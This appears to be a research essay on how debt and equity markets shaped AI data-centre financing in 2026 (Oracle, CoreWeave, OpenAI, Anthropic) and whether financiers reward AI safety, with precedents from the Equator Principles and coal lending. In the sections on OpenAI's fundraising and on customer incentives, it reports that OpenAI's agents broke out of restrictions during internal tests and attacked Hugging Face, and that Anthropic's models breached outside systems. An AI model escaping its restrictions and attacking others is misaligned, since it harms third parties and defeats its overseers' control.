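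Suppose twenty banks each limit their exposure to any one tenant to $1 billion, and each has already lent $800 million against Oracle's rent. Together they can lend only $4 billion more for an Oracle site, whatever interest rate the borrower offers. If Microsoft rents the same building, and the banks have lent nothing against its rent, they can lend $20 billion. Actual loans are of a similar size. Vantage's $38 billion came from more than 50 lenders, an average of less than $760 million each.

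While these buyers were near their limits, JPMorgan Chase and other banks struggled for months to sell the loans they had made. The unsold loans stayed on the banks' books and left less room for new ones. Lenders also doubted Oracle itself, which was spending more cash than it brought in and relied on a loss-making customer for much of its future revenue. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt roughly quadrupled between September 2025 and March 2026.

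Oracle lost a building at Abilene and Microsoft gained one, so the amount of computing there did not fall. Microsoft both trains its own models and rents computing to other developers. The effect on total computing is harder to work out. If Microsoft would otherwise have built somewhere else, and Oracle found no replacement, there is one fewer site. But if electricity limits construction, as Kohli and colleagues believe, companies will use all the sites that have power, and lenders mostly influence who rents them.

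Oracle also found other money. Some large banks stayed out of the financing for a Michigan campus planned for Oracle, so the developer, Related Digital, chose Bank of America to arrange it, partly because that bank had less lending tied to Oracle. Related then decided to sell bonds instead of taking out a construction loan, and PIMCO was set to buy a large share of them. Lenders generally became more comfortable once Oracle said it would raise about $50 billion in 2026 by selling shares and bonds. Their earlier reluctance may have helped push Oracle to raise more money from shareholders, which protects lenders, but Oracle said all its data centres for OpenAI remained on schedule.

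By October some of these projects were late, though lenders had not caused the delays. The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* reports that state regulators had delayed their timetable for approving the power grid that the Wisconsin campus needs. Oracle was also struggling to get power permits in New Mexico. Investors then marked down the loans, to about 90 cents on the dollar for some of the $38 billion and about 80 cents for some of the New Mexico debt.

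### How CoreWeave borrowed

CoreWeave began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and later used its Nvidia chips for AI. The Information's *How CoreWeave’s Debt Binge Brought a Perilous Moment of Reckoning* recounts that in early 2023 Steve Schwarzman, chief executive of Blackstone, and his senior colleagues debated whether to put billions of dollars into the little-known company. They faced a very large case of the newcomer's problem in Diamond's model.

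CoreWeave's loans deal with that problem by relying on payments from its customers. A subsidiary owns the chips for a particular contract and receives the customer's payments, and the lenders take what they are owed before CoreWeave gets anything. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares seven of these loan agreements. On the riskiest part of one older loan, CoreWeave pays 13 percentage points above a benchmark rate and can borrow 60% of the cost of the equipment. On a loan it signed in March 2026, it pays 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark and can borrow up to 90%.

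Diamond's model predicts that rates fall over time for a borrower that keeps repaying, but CoreWeave's customers explain at least part of the fall here. Contracts with Meta reportedly secure the March loan (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave*). Another loan covers 90% of the cost of chips for one class of customer contract and 75% for the next, and press reports identify the customers as Microsoft and OpenAI, respectively. For $1 billion of chips, CoreWeave would have to find $100 million elsewhere if the customer were Microsoft and $250 million if it were OpenAI. Lenders thus already make it harder for CoreWeave to buy computing for one AI developer than for another, based on how likely each is to pay.

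Lenders eased their terms in the first half of 2026. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, reports that in June the builder Applied Digital raised $1.59 billion at 7% for a CoreWeave data centre, compared with 10% the previous November. CoreWeave sold unsecured bonds, which give their holders no claim on particular chips, at between 9.6% and 9.8%.

CoreWeave's debt rose from $35.6 billion at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), to about $46.9 billion at the end of September. It more than doubled over the first nine months of the year, growing by $25.9 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found that the subsidiaries that hold the deals owed only about $8 billion of the new debt. The parent company owed nearly all the rest, including $14.5 billion of ordinary and convertible bonds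 not secured by chips.

The parent needs so much money because the deal loans don't cover everything. The newest one pays for at most 70% of the equipment, so the parent has to pay for at least 30%, as well as its overheads and the interest on its own bonds.

### The fall in CoreWeave's bonds

Bondholders sold heavily in mid-October. Protos (2026) reports that by 14 October CoreWeave's bonds due in 2032 had fallen from 100 cents on the dollar to 75, and five-year insurance on its debt cost 1,130 basis points. By the calculation used earlier for Oracle, that price implies about a 19% chance of default each year, or 60% to 65% over five years, which again is probably too high. In November, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put CoreWeave's chance of bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%, though a company can also default without going bankrupt.

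Investors told The Business Times they worried about the length of CoreWeave's commitments. The company leases buildings for 15 years or more but rents out the computing inside them for shorter periods. If a customer such as Meta or Microsoft doesn't renew, CoreWeave still owes rent on a building full of ageing chips. Some investors compared CoreWeave with WeWork, an office-rental company that got into trouble with a similar mismatch. CoreWeave rejects the comparison.

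The company's accounts gave them more reason to worry. In the third quarter, its revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion, but interest cost $846 million, four times its operating income. Over nine months, it spent $23.6 billion on capital projects, while its operations brought in $5.6 billion of cash.

The sell-off didn't change what CoreWeave paid on its existing bonds, but it made new ones very expensive. Unlike with the chip loan at the start of this section, borrowers usually pay only interest on such bonds until the end of the term, when they repay the principal. $5 billion of new bonds would cost $485 million a year at 9.7% interest and $750 million at 15%.

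### Doing without bondholders

On 10 November CoreWeave told investors that it would sell no more unsecured parent debt through 2027 "at current yields". It planned to pay for its expansion mainly with deal loans, its own cash, credit from equipment suppliers and advance payments from customers. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, adds that Agrawal expected to raise less than $5 billion at the parent by the end of 2027, an estimate he later said assumed no new customer contracts.

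On the same day, four weeks after its bonds collapsed, CoreWeave raised the lower end of its forecast for 2026 capital spending from $35 billion to $37 billion and kept the upper end at $39 billion. dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026) attributes the change to plans to deliver computing to customers sooner. The collapse therefore didn't slow CoreWeave's purchases that year, but the company had probably ordered most of the equipment before October, so any slowdown would appear in 2027 or later.

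Customers are becoming one of CoreWeave's main sources of money. Management said that customers had paid something in advance on 70% of its deals in 2026, in some cases the full value of the contract, and CoreWeave (2026) expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits within three months. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes customers as taking over part of lenders' role. If a lender refuses CoreWeave, customers can therefore still provide some of the money, and they have little reason to refuse because they want the computing. Only customers with spare cash can do this, which favours Meta over a start-up.

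Suppliers lend too. CoreWeave's debt to them rose from $4.2 billion to $6.9 billion in the third quarter, and the parent company is responsible for repaying it. Nvidia also bought $2 billion of new CoreWeave shares in 2026.

Cape Fear Advisors doubts that this will be enough, because the plan gives up the kind of borrowing that paid for most of the parent's share in 2026. The principal that CoreWeave must repay in 2027 grew from $6.2 billion to $11 billion in one quarter, and Cape Fear estimates 43% to 62% of it lies outside the deal loans. The parent may also have to support the deals. Under one loan, if a customer negotiates a smaller contract, the repayment schedule stays the same unless the lenders agree to change it, and CoreWeave must make up the difference.

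The bonds fell further in late November. Brian Venturo, one of CoreWeave's founders, announced that he had bought $30 million of the company's bonds due in 2031, which then yielded close to 16%, and would hold them to maturity. ABC Money's *CoreWeave bond purchase* (2026) reports that this was about 2.5% of the more than $1.2 billion of CoreWeave shares he had sold since the company's stock-market listing in March 2025.

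Then, in early December, CoreWeave borrowed easily. It sought a six-year loan to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Dalton, Georgia. The chips and a contract with Meta secure the loan, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*. CoreWeave first proposed paying 3.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate. Investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, so it cut the margin to 3 points and borrowed $4.35 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本*.

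CoreWeave had earlier said that it expected such a loan to yield 7% to 7.5%, while its unsecured bonds yielded around 16% in the same week. Investors would accept less than half the return if Meta's payments and the chips backed the debt. The bonds due in 2032 had fallen to 71.75 cents on the dollar but recovered to 79.25 cents by 3 December, although insuring CoreWeave's debt still cost more than twice as much as in June.

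The relief was brief, because by 4 December the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI would miss its own fourth-quarter revenue target by almost 20%. *CoreWeave Aktie*, a German account of the week, puts the OpenAI contracts at up to $22.4 billion, about a sixth of CoreWeave's contracted future revenue. CoreWeave's shares fell about 7% in after-hours trading. The December loan shows that CoreWeave can still finance chips for Meta, but not whether lenders would also finance chips for OpenAI.

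### Had lenders stopped lending?

On 25 October Elon Musk, who runs the rocket and AI company SpaceX, wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He also predicted that few of the more than 200 neoclouds would survive as they are, according to ANI's *Musk says SpaceX raised $40 bn in debt*. He said SpaceX had been able to borrow $40 billion for chips because it also earns money from rocket launches and satellite internet.

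SpaceX had not quite closed the deal. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts 'Guppy-Level Death' for Cloud Rivals* cites a company filing from the following day that describes a binding commitment and a lease still to come. An entity managed by Apollo would buy the chips and lease them to SpaceX for a little over five years, at a rate the parties had not yet set. Sriram's *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* reports that SpaceX aimed to finalise the deal by the end of the year. Musk gave no figures on lending to anyone else, and he runs a company that competes with neoclouds for chips and investors' money.

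Taken literally, Musk's claim was wrong. CoreWeave makes its money from AI data centres, and less than six weeks later investors offered it more than twice what it wanted to borrow. Banks also agreed that October to finance $63 billion of equipment for Anthropic. But in both cases lenders could rely on a stronger company for repayment, Meta in the first and Broadcom in the second. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a neocloud could no longer borrow cheaply on its own promise to repay.

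Small neoclouds may have fared much worse. Like the unrated governments in the study by Beaulieu and colleagues, a company with no contract from Meta or Microsoft and no supplier willing to back it would be missing from the deals that closed. Without figures on refused applications, nobody can say how many such companies there are. The research firm Gartner forecast in October that more than 80% of neoclouds could stop operating independently by 2030. That figure includes mergers, after which the new owner would probably keep using the chips.

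### Which borrowers credit limits bind

Bond prices at the start of December give a rough ranking of the companies that buy, sell and rent out computing. The yields come from *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, a German article that took them from a single data provider. The last column applies each yield to the five-year, $8 billion loan from the start of this section.

| Company | Bond due | Yield | Yearly payment on $8 billion |
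|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2031 | 5.5% | $1.87 billion |
| Nvidia | 2031 | 5.6% | $1.88 billion |
| Broadcom | 2035 | 6.4% | $1.92 billion |
| Oracle | 2035 | 8.7% | $2.04 billion |
| CoreWeave | 2031 | 16.2% | $2.45 billion |

CoreWeave's yield is three times Amazon's, but its payment would be only 31% higher, so a very profitable purchase could still be worthwhile. Lenders restrict weak borrowers more by limiting how much they lend than by charging higher rates. For example, they cap their exposure to Oracle or cover 75% of a chip's cost instead of 90%.

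Neither the price nor the amount of credit available did much to hold back the strongest companies. Meta and Alphabet paid only modestly more on recent debt, according to The Business Times. Over three months the typical spread on Oracle's bonds widened by 178 basis points, while the spreads of four large cloud rivals widened by 15. Morgan Stanley's analysts expected big technology companies to cover only about half of their AI spending through 2028 from operating cash, so Global Data Center Hub goes too far in writing that hyperscalers pay for data centres that way. A general refusal by lenders would therefore slow even the strongest companies, but none came in 2026.

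OpenAI is more exposed to lenders' decisions than its size suggests, because several of the companies that supply it with computing or money have borrowed heavily. Oracle and CoreWeave rent it computing. SoftBank completed a $30 billion investment in it on 1 October, shortly after borrowing $11 billion at nearly 10%. When lenders cap their exposure to Oracle or charge SoftBank more, they indirectly limit OpenAI. OpenAI has other options, and Vossos reports that Broadcom was outlining a large financing for chips it is developing with OpenAI. But Google and Meta could raise money far more easily, so a long credit squeeze would tend to move computing towards them, regardless of which developer was most careful.

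Tighter lending also partly offsets its own effect on purchases. John Lloyd of the investment firm Janus Henderson observed that slower financing makes existing AI infrastructure more valuable. If fewer data centres open, the owners of those in operation can charge higher rents, which makes some purchases worthwhile again despite the higher interest. The chips that earned $2 billion a year, too little to justify borrowing at 12% interest, would need to earn only 11% more to justify it.

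Throughout 2026, the reasons lenders and investors gave were about repayment: too much exposure to one tenant, data centres without power, and customers who might leave before the debt was repaid. Agrawal said that credit investors choosing among borrowers like CoreWeave looked at the quality of a company's customer contracts, its technology and its record of delivering on time. Lenders seldom explain a refusal in public, so some may have had undisclosed worries about safety, but the refusals make sense without them. In Abilene the objection was to Oracle's credit, and the developer met it by finding a tenant with better credit.

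## Do financiers have a reason to care about safety as well as repayment?

A lender that looks only at repayment may still care about safety, because an AI incident could bankrupt the borrower. Suppose lenders hold $10 billion of a developer's debt, the chance that an incident causes a default is 1% a year, and a default would cost them 40% of the debt. Their expected loss from incidents is $40 million a year, so they should charge an extra 40 basis points in interest to cover the risk.

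Suppose the same incident would cost people outside the company $100 billion. Their expected loss is $1 billion a year, 25 times the lenders'. If the developer could halve the chance of an incident by spending $200 million a year on testing, outsiders would gain $500 million a year and the lenders $20 million. Even if the lenders passed their whole saving on to the developer, it would cover only a tenth of the testing.

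A discount of 20 basis points would also be hard to notice, since it is about one-fortieth of the 8.5% interest on the junior part of Anthropic's chip loan. Lenders would have to guess at the discount because they have no history of defaults caused by AI incidents to estimate the 1% from.

### Where a lender's losses stop

Limited liability means shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but don't have to pay the company's debts. Lenders can likewise lose only what they lent, except in special cases where a court holds the lender itself responsible. If an accident does more damage than the company can pay for, the victims bear the rest of the loss.

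The table shows how this works for the $10 billion of debt, assuming that the company has $6 billion left after the incident and that lenders and victims share it in proportion to what they are owed.

| Victims' claims | Lenders lose | Victims' unpaid claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.0 billion | None |
| $10 billion | $7.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| $100 billion | $9.5 billion | $94.5 billion |
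| $1 trillion | $9.9 billion | $994 billion |

When the harm grows from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the lenders' loss rises by only about 5%. They have a reason to prevent an accident that would ruin the company, but almost no further reason to prevent one ten times worse. Lenders with collateral have even less reason, because they can take the chips or the building before the victims are paid anything from their sale.

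Financial losses would stop mattering if AI killed everyone. thezvi remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would then perform identically. An investor who foresaw that outcome couldn't profit from it, so market prices are a poor guide to the danger.

A developer's lenders also lose nothing from victims' claims unless the victims win. *AI-agenterna gick bananas*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS on OpenAI's security incidents, quotes an unnamed Silicon Valley lawyer who expects years of argument over whether responsibility for an AI agent (a model that acts on its own) lies with its maker or with the person who deployed it. If courts mostly blame the person who deployed it, a harmful agent may cost its developer very little.

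A backstop gives lenders even less reason to care about safety. If a supplier promises to cover three-quarters of their loss, their expected loss falls from $40 million a year to $10 million, and the extra testing is worth only $5 million a year to them. The supplier takes on the other $30 million, so it has some reason to want the testing done, but like Broadcom, it must weigh that against its own sales.

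### What a pause costs a borrower

Some safety measures, such as a pause, make default more likely because the developer still owes rent on its computing. Repaying the $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's chips evenly over five years takes about $1.7 billion of principal a quarter, plus interest.

Anthropic would also owe money to other suppliers during a pause. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic will owe SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is in place, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Anthropic has also agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, an average of $2.75 billion a quarter. Over a three-month pause, it would owe about $14 billion on these two contracts and the principal of the chip loan.

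Anthropic could avoid some of this cost by planning a longer pause. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that either side could cancel an earlier SpaceX contract, worth $1.25 billion a month, on ninety days' notice. Anthropic would still pay about $3.75 billion during the notice period, so cancelling wouldn't help with a three-month pause. It might also need the capacity back after the pause, and PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

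How much a pause worries a creditor depends on what the developer stops doing. If it stops only training, it can keep selling its existing models, and its revenue suffers later, if rivals release something better. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. That figure overstates the danger, because many of those customers would presumably have stayed with an older model if Anthropic had offered nothing newer. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they are free to leave.

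If the developer stops selling, it loses revenue immediately. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, three months without sales would cost Anthropic about 7% of the $237 billion it had after its listing. OpenAI could absorb such a loss less easily. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that it had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. A quarter without sales would roughly double that loss, minus what OpenAI saved by not running its models for customers.

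Anthropic's prospectus warns of this problem in general terms. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that customers pay for what they use while many computing costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave the company short of cash and more likely to default under its financing agreements.

A creditor should favour a pause that prevents more losses from incidents than it causes by reducing revenue. Suppose a pause halves the chance of a ruinous incident, which saves the lenders of the $10 billion of debt $20 million a year. If only training stops, and the lost revenue raises the chance of default by 0.2 percentage points, the pause costs them $8 million and they should support it. If sales stop too, and the chance of default rises by 2 points, the pause costs them $80 million and they should oppose it, even though outsiders gain $500 million in both cases.

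Creditors are most likely to favour caution when the borrower has plenty of cash, or when carrying on would bring lawsuits or a ban. They also have more reason to care about safety when the loan is long. Someone who has lent for twenty years bears the risk of every model the company releases in that time, whereas a lender due for repayment in three months wants the borrower to keep earning and expects to be repaid before most accidents could happen.

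### OpenAI's fundraising after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI's agents broke out of their restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training in the following weeks. If investors cared about safety, or about what an accident might cost them, OpenAI should have found it harder to raise money.

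| 2026 | What happened | Amount | Valuation of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI closed a funding round | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| September | It sought more money | At least $30 billion | About $1.4 trillion |
| 6 November | Investors paid a first instalment | About $11 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| Mid-November | The total reached | $15 billion | $1.25 trillion |

OpenAI got about half the money it had wanted, at a valuation 11% lower. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company had already cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. Even so, investors valued OpenAI at about 47% more than they had before the attack. The autumn figures come from unnamed sources. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) also cautions that the two valuations may have been measured differently,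 since the March valuation includes the money raised in that round.

Investors had other reasons to be wary by November. Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, links the smaller round to a slump in AI shares and fears that companies were overspending on infrastructure and that data centres would be harder to build after the midterm elections. Over the same period, potential buyers of Anthropic's shares lowered the valuation they were discussing from $1.5 trillion to $1.2–1.3 trillion.

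OpenAI's valuation fell by less than Anthropic's, which suggests that the two declines had a common cause and that investors weren't punishing OpenAI for the attack. However, Anthropic's models had also breached outside systems, so investors may have marked both companies down for their incidents, or for the regulation that might follow.

The attack and the safety work that followed had a clearer effect on OpenAI's plans for a stock-market listing, but its management made the decision. On 12 September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety and calling it an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). Later that month, he said that going public during such a change could put pressure on OpenAI to place investors' expectations ahead of safety (Raj, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*).

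Altman may also have had commercial reasons to wait. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first. OpenAI could still raise money from other sources while it waited. Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) lists technology companies, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds, which invest for governments, and adds that a private company doesn't have to report to shareholders constantly. A delay meant to protect safety work therefore also leaves outsiders with less information about that work.

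Anthropic's experience suggests that investors will put up with visible caution. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Buyers still paid more for the shares than the company had first asked.

Investors have funded Anthropic despite signs that it was weakening its commitment to safety. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, recounts that a published grade of Anthropic's safety fell to 1.7 in October 2025. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate and raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Its next private round valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that investors could have disliked the change and still paid more, so neither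 round reveals how much weight they gave to safety.

Some analysts do treat safety as a financial question. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said the more immediate issue was what misbehaving models meant for Anthropic's ability to grow. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes calls misbehaving agents "a real investment risk" and lists ways they could cost a developer money, including lawsuits, tighter rules, slower launches and lost trust among business customers. The 1% in the loan example could come about in these ways.

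### Did bond prices react to the call for a slowdown?

On 12 September, Amodei publicly called for developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Altman and Musk agreed. If bondholders had believed a slowdown was coming, AI companies' bond prices should have moved.

GlobalCapital's *Dreams of an AI slowdown won't keep the bond market safe*, published that week, predicted little effect on borrowing. It argued that Amodei wanted to slow the development of new models, not the use of existing ones, so businesses would keep adopting AI, and hyperscalers would keep building data centres and selling bonds to pay for them. A slowdown enforced by the government was also unlikely, because President Trump had scorned the idea.

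The Amazon bond sale that the article cites as an example of strong demand can't show how investors responded to the call, because it took place the week before. Amazon received orders of almost £10.7 billion for that £4.25 billion issue. A better test would compare the spreads on AI companies' bonds with those of similarly rated companies just before and after the call. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether bondholders reacted.

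Even a clear movement in prices would be hard to interpret. A slowdown could make bonds safer by preventing accidents and reducing heavy new borrowing, or riskier by delaying the revenue needed to repay them. The two effects could cancel out and leave prices unchanged, even if investors took the call seriously. Altman also ruled out a 2026 listing on the same day, so traders had two pieces of news to react to when markets reopened. The steep fall in CoreWeave's bonds came a month later, and investors gave other reasons for it.

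### The case for pressure from investors

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that investors can reward safer developers through due diligence, the checks they make on a company before investing in it. For an AI developer, these could cover its security, the quality of its models and its exposure to lawsuits. Companies that reduced their risks would raise money on better terms, and their rivals would copy them.

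The paper expresses an investment's appeal as its risk-adjusted value:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes that variation. Suppose a careless developer offers an average return of $10 billion with a σ of $6 billion. A careful developer spends more on testing, so it offers $9.5 billion with a σ of $4 billion. An investor with a λ of 0.5 values the careless developer at $7 billion and the careful one at $7.5 billion, so the careful one can raise money more cheaply.

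The ranking reverses if investors worry less about risk. With a λ of 0.1, the careless company is worth $9.4 billion and the careful one $9.1 billion. Tomei and colleagues observe that λ is low when investors are excited about AI, so the pressure for safety may be weakest when developers are raising the most money.

They also acknowledge that E(X) counts only the investor's own returns, so it normally leaves out harm to strangers. In the loan example, the investor's calculation could therefore omit $960 million of the $1 billion in expected yearly harm, even if the lenders' $40 million fairly measured the part that reaches financiers.

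Investors can't reward safety that they can't observe, so the paper proposes standard disclosures. For example, developers would publish how much computing they use each quarter for training and how much for safety work, and the results of tests in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. An investor could then compare companies without being an expert in AI.

Better information wouldn't always make investors more cautious. Tomei and colleagues let λ change with how much less investors know than the company does:

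λ(I) = λ₀e^(sI)

In the paper's model, disclosure makes investors more careful if ignorance had made them bold, but it brings more money into AI if ignorance had made them timid. The paper counts the extra investment as a benefit because timid investors neglect worthwhile projects, but it could also speed up the purchases that a check is supposed to restrain.

Tomei and colleagues cite the oil company BP as an example of investor pressure. After its Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, BP paid $65 billion for clean-up and legal settlements, and its market value fell by $105 billion, or 55%. The paper credits investors with making BP disclose more about its liabilities and improve its safety procedures.

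The BP case is better evidence for liability than for due diligence. Investors didn't prevent the spill. They pressed BP afterward, when they could see what it would cost. That cost reached them because governments and courts made BP pay, and BP could afford to. The paper's overall claim is that markets can support regulation but can't protect society on their own.

### The case for pressure from customers

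Customers may give developers a reason to be safe even if investors never ask about it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

The events unfold in four steps:

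1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much to spend on further safety training of its own.
4. The firms compete for customers.

A firm's cost per unit sold is a + b/N^β, where N is the effective amount of safety-training data. The parameter b determines how expensive accidents are, and β determines how quickly more data reduces accident costs. The cost a would remain even with unlimited data. If β is 0.5, halving accident costs takes four times as much data, and cutting them to a quarter takes sixteen times as much.

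In the main version of the model, the developer pays for none of these accidents. It still invests in safety because a safer AI model saves its customers money, so they will pay a higher fee for it. But the developer doesn't keep all of the gain, which weakens this incentive. Suppose safety work that costs the developer $10 million would save each of five firms $4 million, or $20 million in total. If bargaining gives the developer 40% of the savings, it receives $8 million and won't do the work, even though the developer and the firms together would be $10 million better off if it did.

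Competing firms, however, invest in safety partly to win business from their rivals, so they generally spend more on it than would maximise the industry's total profit. Tsoy also finds that higher fines for accidents increase investment in safety. Minimum standards can also increase it, but very strict ones may drive the developer out of the market.

Tsoy's model doesn't include lenders or shareholders, but its logic extends to them. If safer AI models earn higher fees, a developer that invests in safety can repay its debts more easily. Its financiers should therefore want it to make any safety investment that pays for itself, even if they don't care about strangers.

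For this to work, customers must bear the cost of accidents, recognise which models are safer and be able to pay more for them. To keep the mathematics manageable, Tsoy also assumes that there is one developer, that the firms are alike and that AI doesn't allow any of them to drive the others out of business. The model covers only everyday errors that become rarer with more training data, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

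The attack on Hugging Face falls outside it for a different reason. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test, so there was no customer to demand a lower fee for the damage. Customers would give OpenAI a financial reason to prevent another attack only if they feared for their own systems and took their business elsewhere.

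## Have financiers made borrowers meet non-financial standards elsewhere?

Banks have sometimes asked borrowers to protect people who have no part in the loan. Most of the evidence concerns pollution, which is like an AI accident in that much of the harm falls on third parties.

### Conditions on large projects

Ten banks launched the Equator Principles in June 2003, after campaigners criticised banks for financing dams, mines and pipelines that damaged forests and displaced people. A bank that adopts the principles promises to fund large projects only if the borrower meets environmental and social standards. Most of these standards come from the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. In project finance, where lenders rely on a single project's income for repayment, the principles cover projects that cost $10 million or more.

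The bank first sorts each project by risk. For the riskiest projects, such as large dams, the borrower must assess the likely harm, plan how to reduce it, consult the people affected and give them a way to complain. A consultant independent of the borrower reviews this work. The borrower promises in the loan agreement to follow its plan and report on progress, and outside experts check those reports while the loan is outstanding.

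If the borrower breaks its promise, the bank works with it to fix the problem. If the borrower doesn't fix it by an agreed deadline, the bank may declare a default, but it doesn't have to. A half-built dam earns nothing, so a bank that declares a default puts its own repayment at risk. The bank has much more power before it pays out the loan. Local residents can't force the bank to act, because the principles give no legal rights to outsiders.

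The Equator Principles Association publishes what banks report about themselves but doesn't audit their loans. Banks can also leave, as Bank of America, Citi, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo did in March 2024, although Citi had been one of the ten founders of the principles.

It is hard to tell how much the principles changed the projects. Suppose 80% of projects funded by member banks have a proper plan for resettling residents, compared with 50% of other projects. That gap could exist even if the principles changed no projects, because careful builders might prefer member banks or careless builders might avoid them.

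The Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States became controversial after 17 banks, several of them Equator members, had arranged to lend it $2.5 billion. In 2016 the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe and thousands of supporters protested that the pipeline threatened the tribe's water and sacred sites. ING, BNP Paribas and DNB sold their parts of the loan in early 2017, but other lenders took them over, and the pipeline opened that June. At the time, the Equator Principles largely accepted compliance with national law as sufficient in wealthy countries. The protests led member banks to revise the principles later to require more consultation with Indigenous peoples in those countries too.

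### Refusing to finance coal

A bank that stops financing an industry doesn't have to negotiate conditions or check whether borrowers keep them. Many banks began to do this with coal around the time of the 2015 Paris climate agreement. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) identified 82 banks that had published coal policies by 2021. These banks had previously supplied about 60% of the industry's debt.

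Some of these policies ruled out few coal deals. The Japanese bank MUFG stopped funding new coal power plants and mountaintop-removal mines. The British bank Barclays also refused to fund expansions, and from 2020 it stopped lending to companies that earned more than half their revenue from coal, a limit that falls to 30% in 2025 and 10% in 2030. Green and Vallee drew up a list of possible coal deals and scored each policy by the share it banned. MUFG scored 0.14 and Barclays 0.93.

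They then measured how exposed each coal company was, using the banks it had borrowed from between 2009 and 2013, before the policies existed:

exposure = Σ (bank's share of the company's past borrowing × strength of the bank's policy)

A company that had raised 60% of its debt through Barclays and 40% through MUFG would score 0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.14, or about 0.61. Companies tend to stay with the same banks, so those with high scores should have had more trouble borrowing once the policies took effect. Green and Vallee tested this on 486 companies, comparing those of similar size in the same country.

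When exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between companies), annual borrowing was about 20% lower. The effect was larger for small companies, for miners and for companies that did little besides coal. In 2020 Kevin Ball, finance chief of the Australian miner Whitehaven Coal, called the company "really well supported" by its banks, but by 2023 he said that coal producers were finding it "increasingly difficult" to attract outside money.

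The 20% figure may overstate the fall in average borrowing because it is based on the logarithm of one plus the amount borrowed, which makes a year without borrowing count as an enormous drop. Green and Vallee also report that higher exposure reduced the chance of borrowing at all in a given year by 3.2 percentage points, or 5.6% of the usual rate. Companies that did borrow didn't raise significantly less. If those amounts were unchanged, average borrowing fell by only about 5.6%. The total long-term debt in the companies' accounts also fell, so they can't have fully replaced the lost borrowing with loans missing from the data.

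Green and Vallee found no sign that companies replaced the lost debt by turning to new banks without coal policies or by selling shares. A company's existing banks may have filled some of the gap, but this is hard to check because the data often don't show how much each bank contributed to a joint loan.

Replacements were probably scarce because the group that withdrew was so large. If banks that supply 60% of an industry's debt all leave, the others must lend two and a half times as much as before to replace them, compared with only about 5% more if banks that supply 5% leave. Green and Vallee contrast coal with Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department campaign that discouraged banks from serving certain businesses. It affected few banks, and Sachdeva and colleagues found that the borrowers fully replaced their lost loans.

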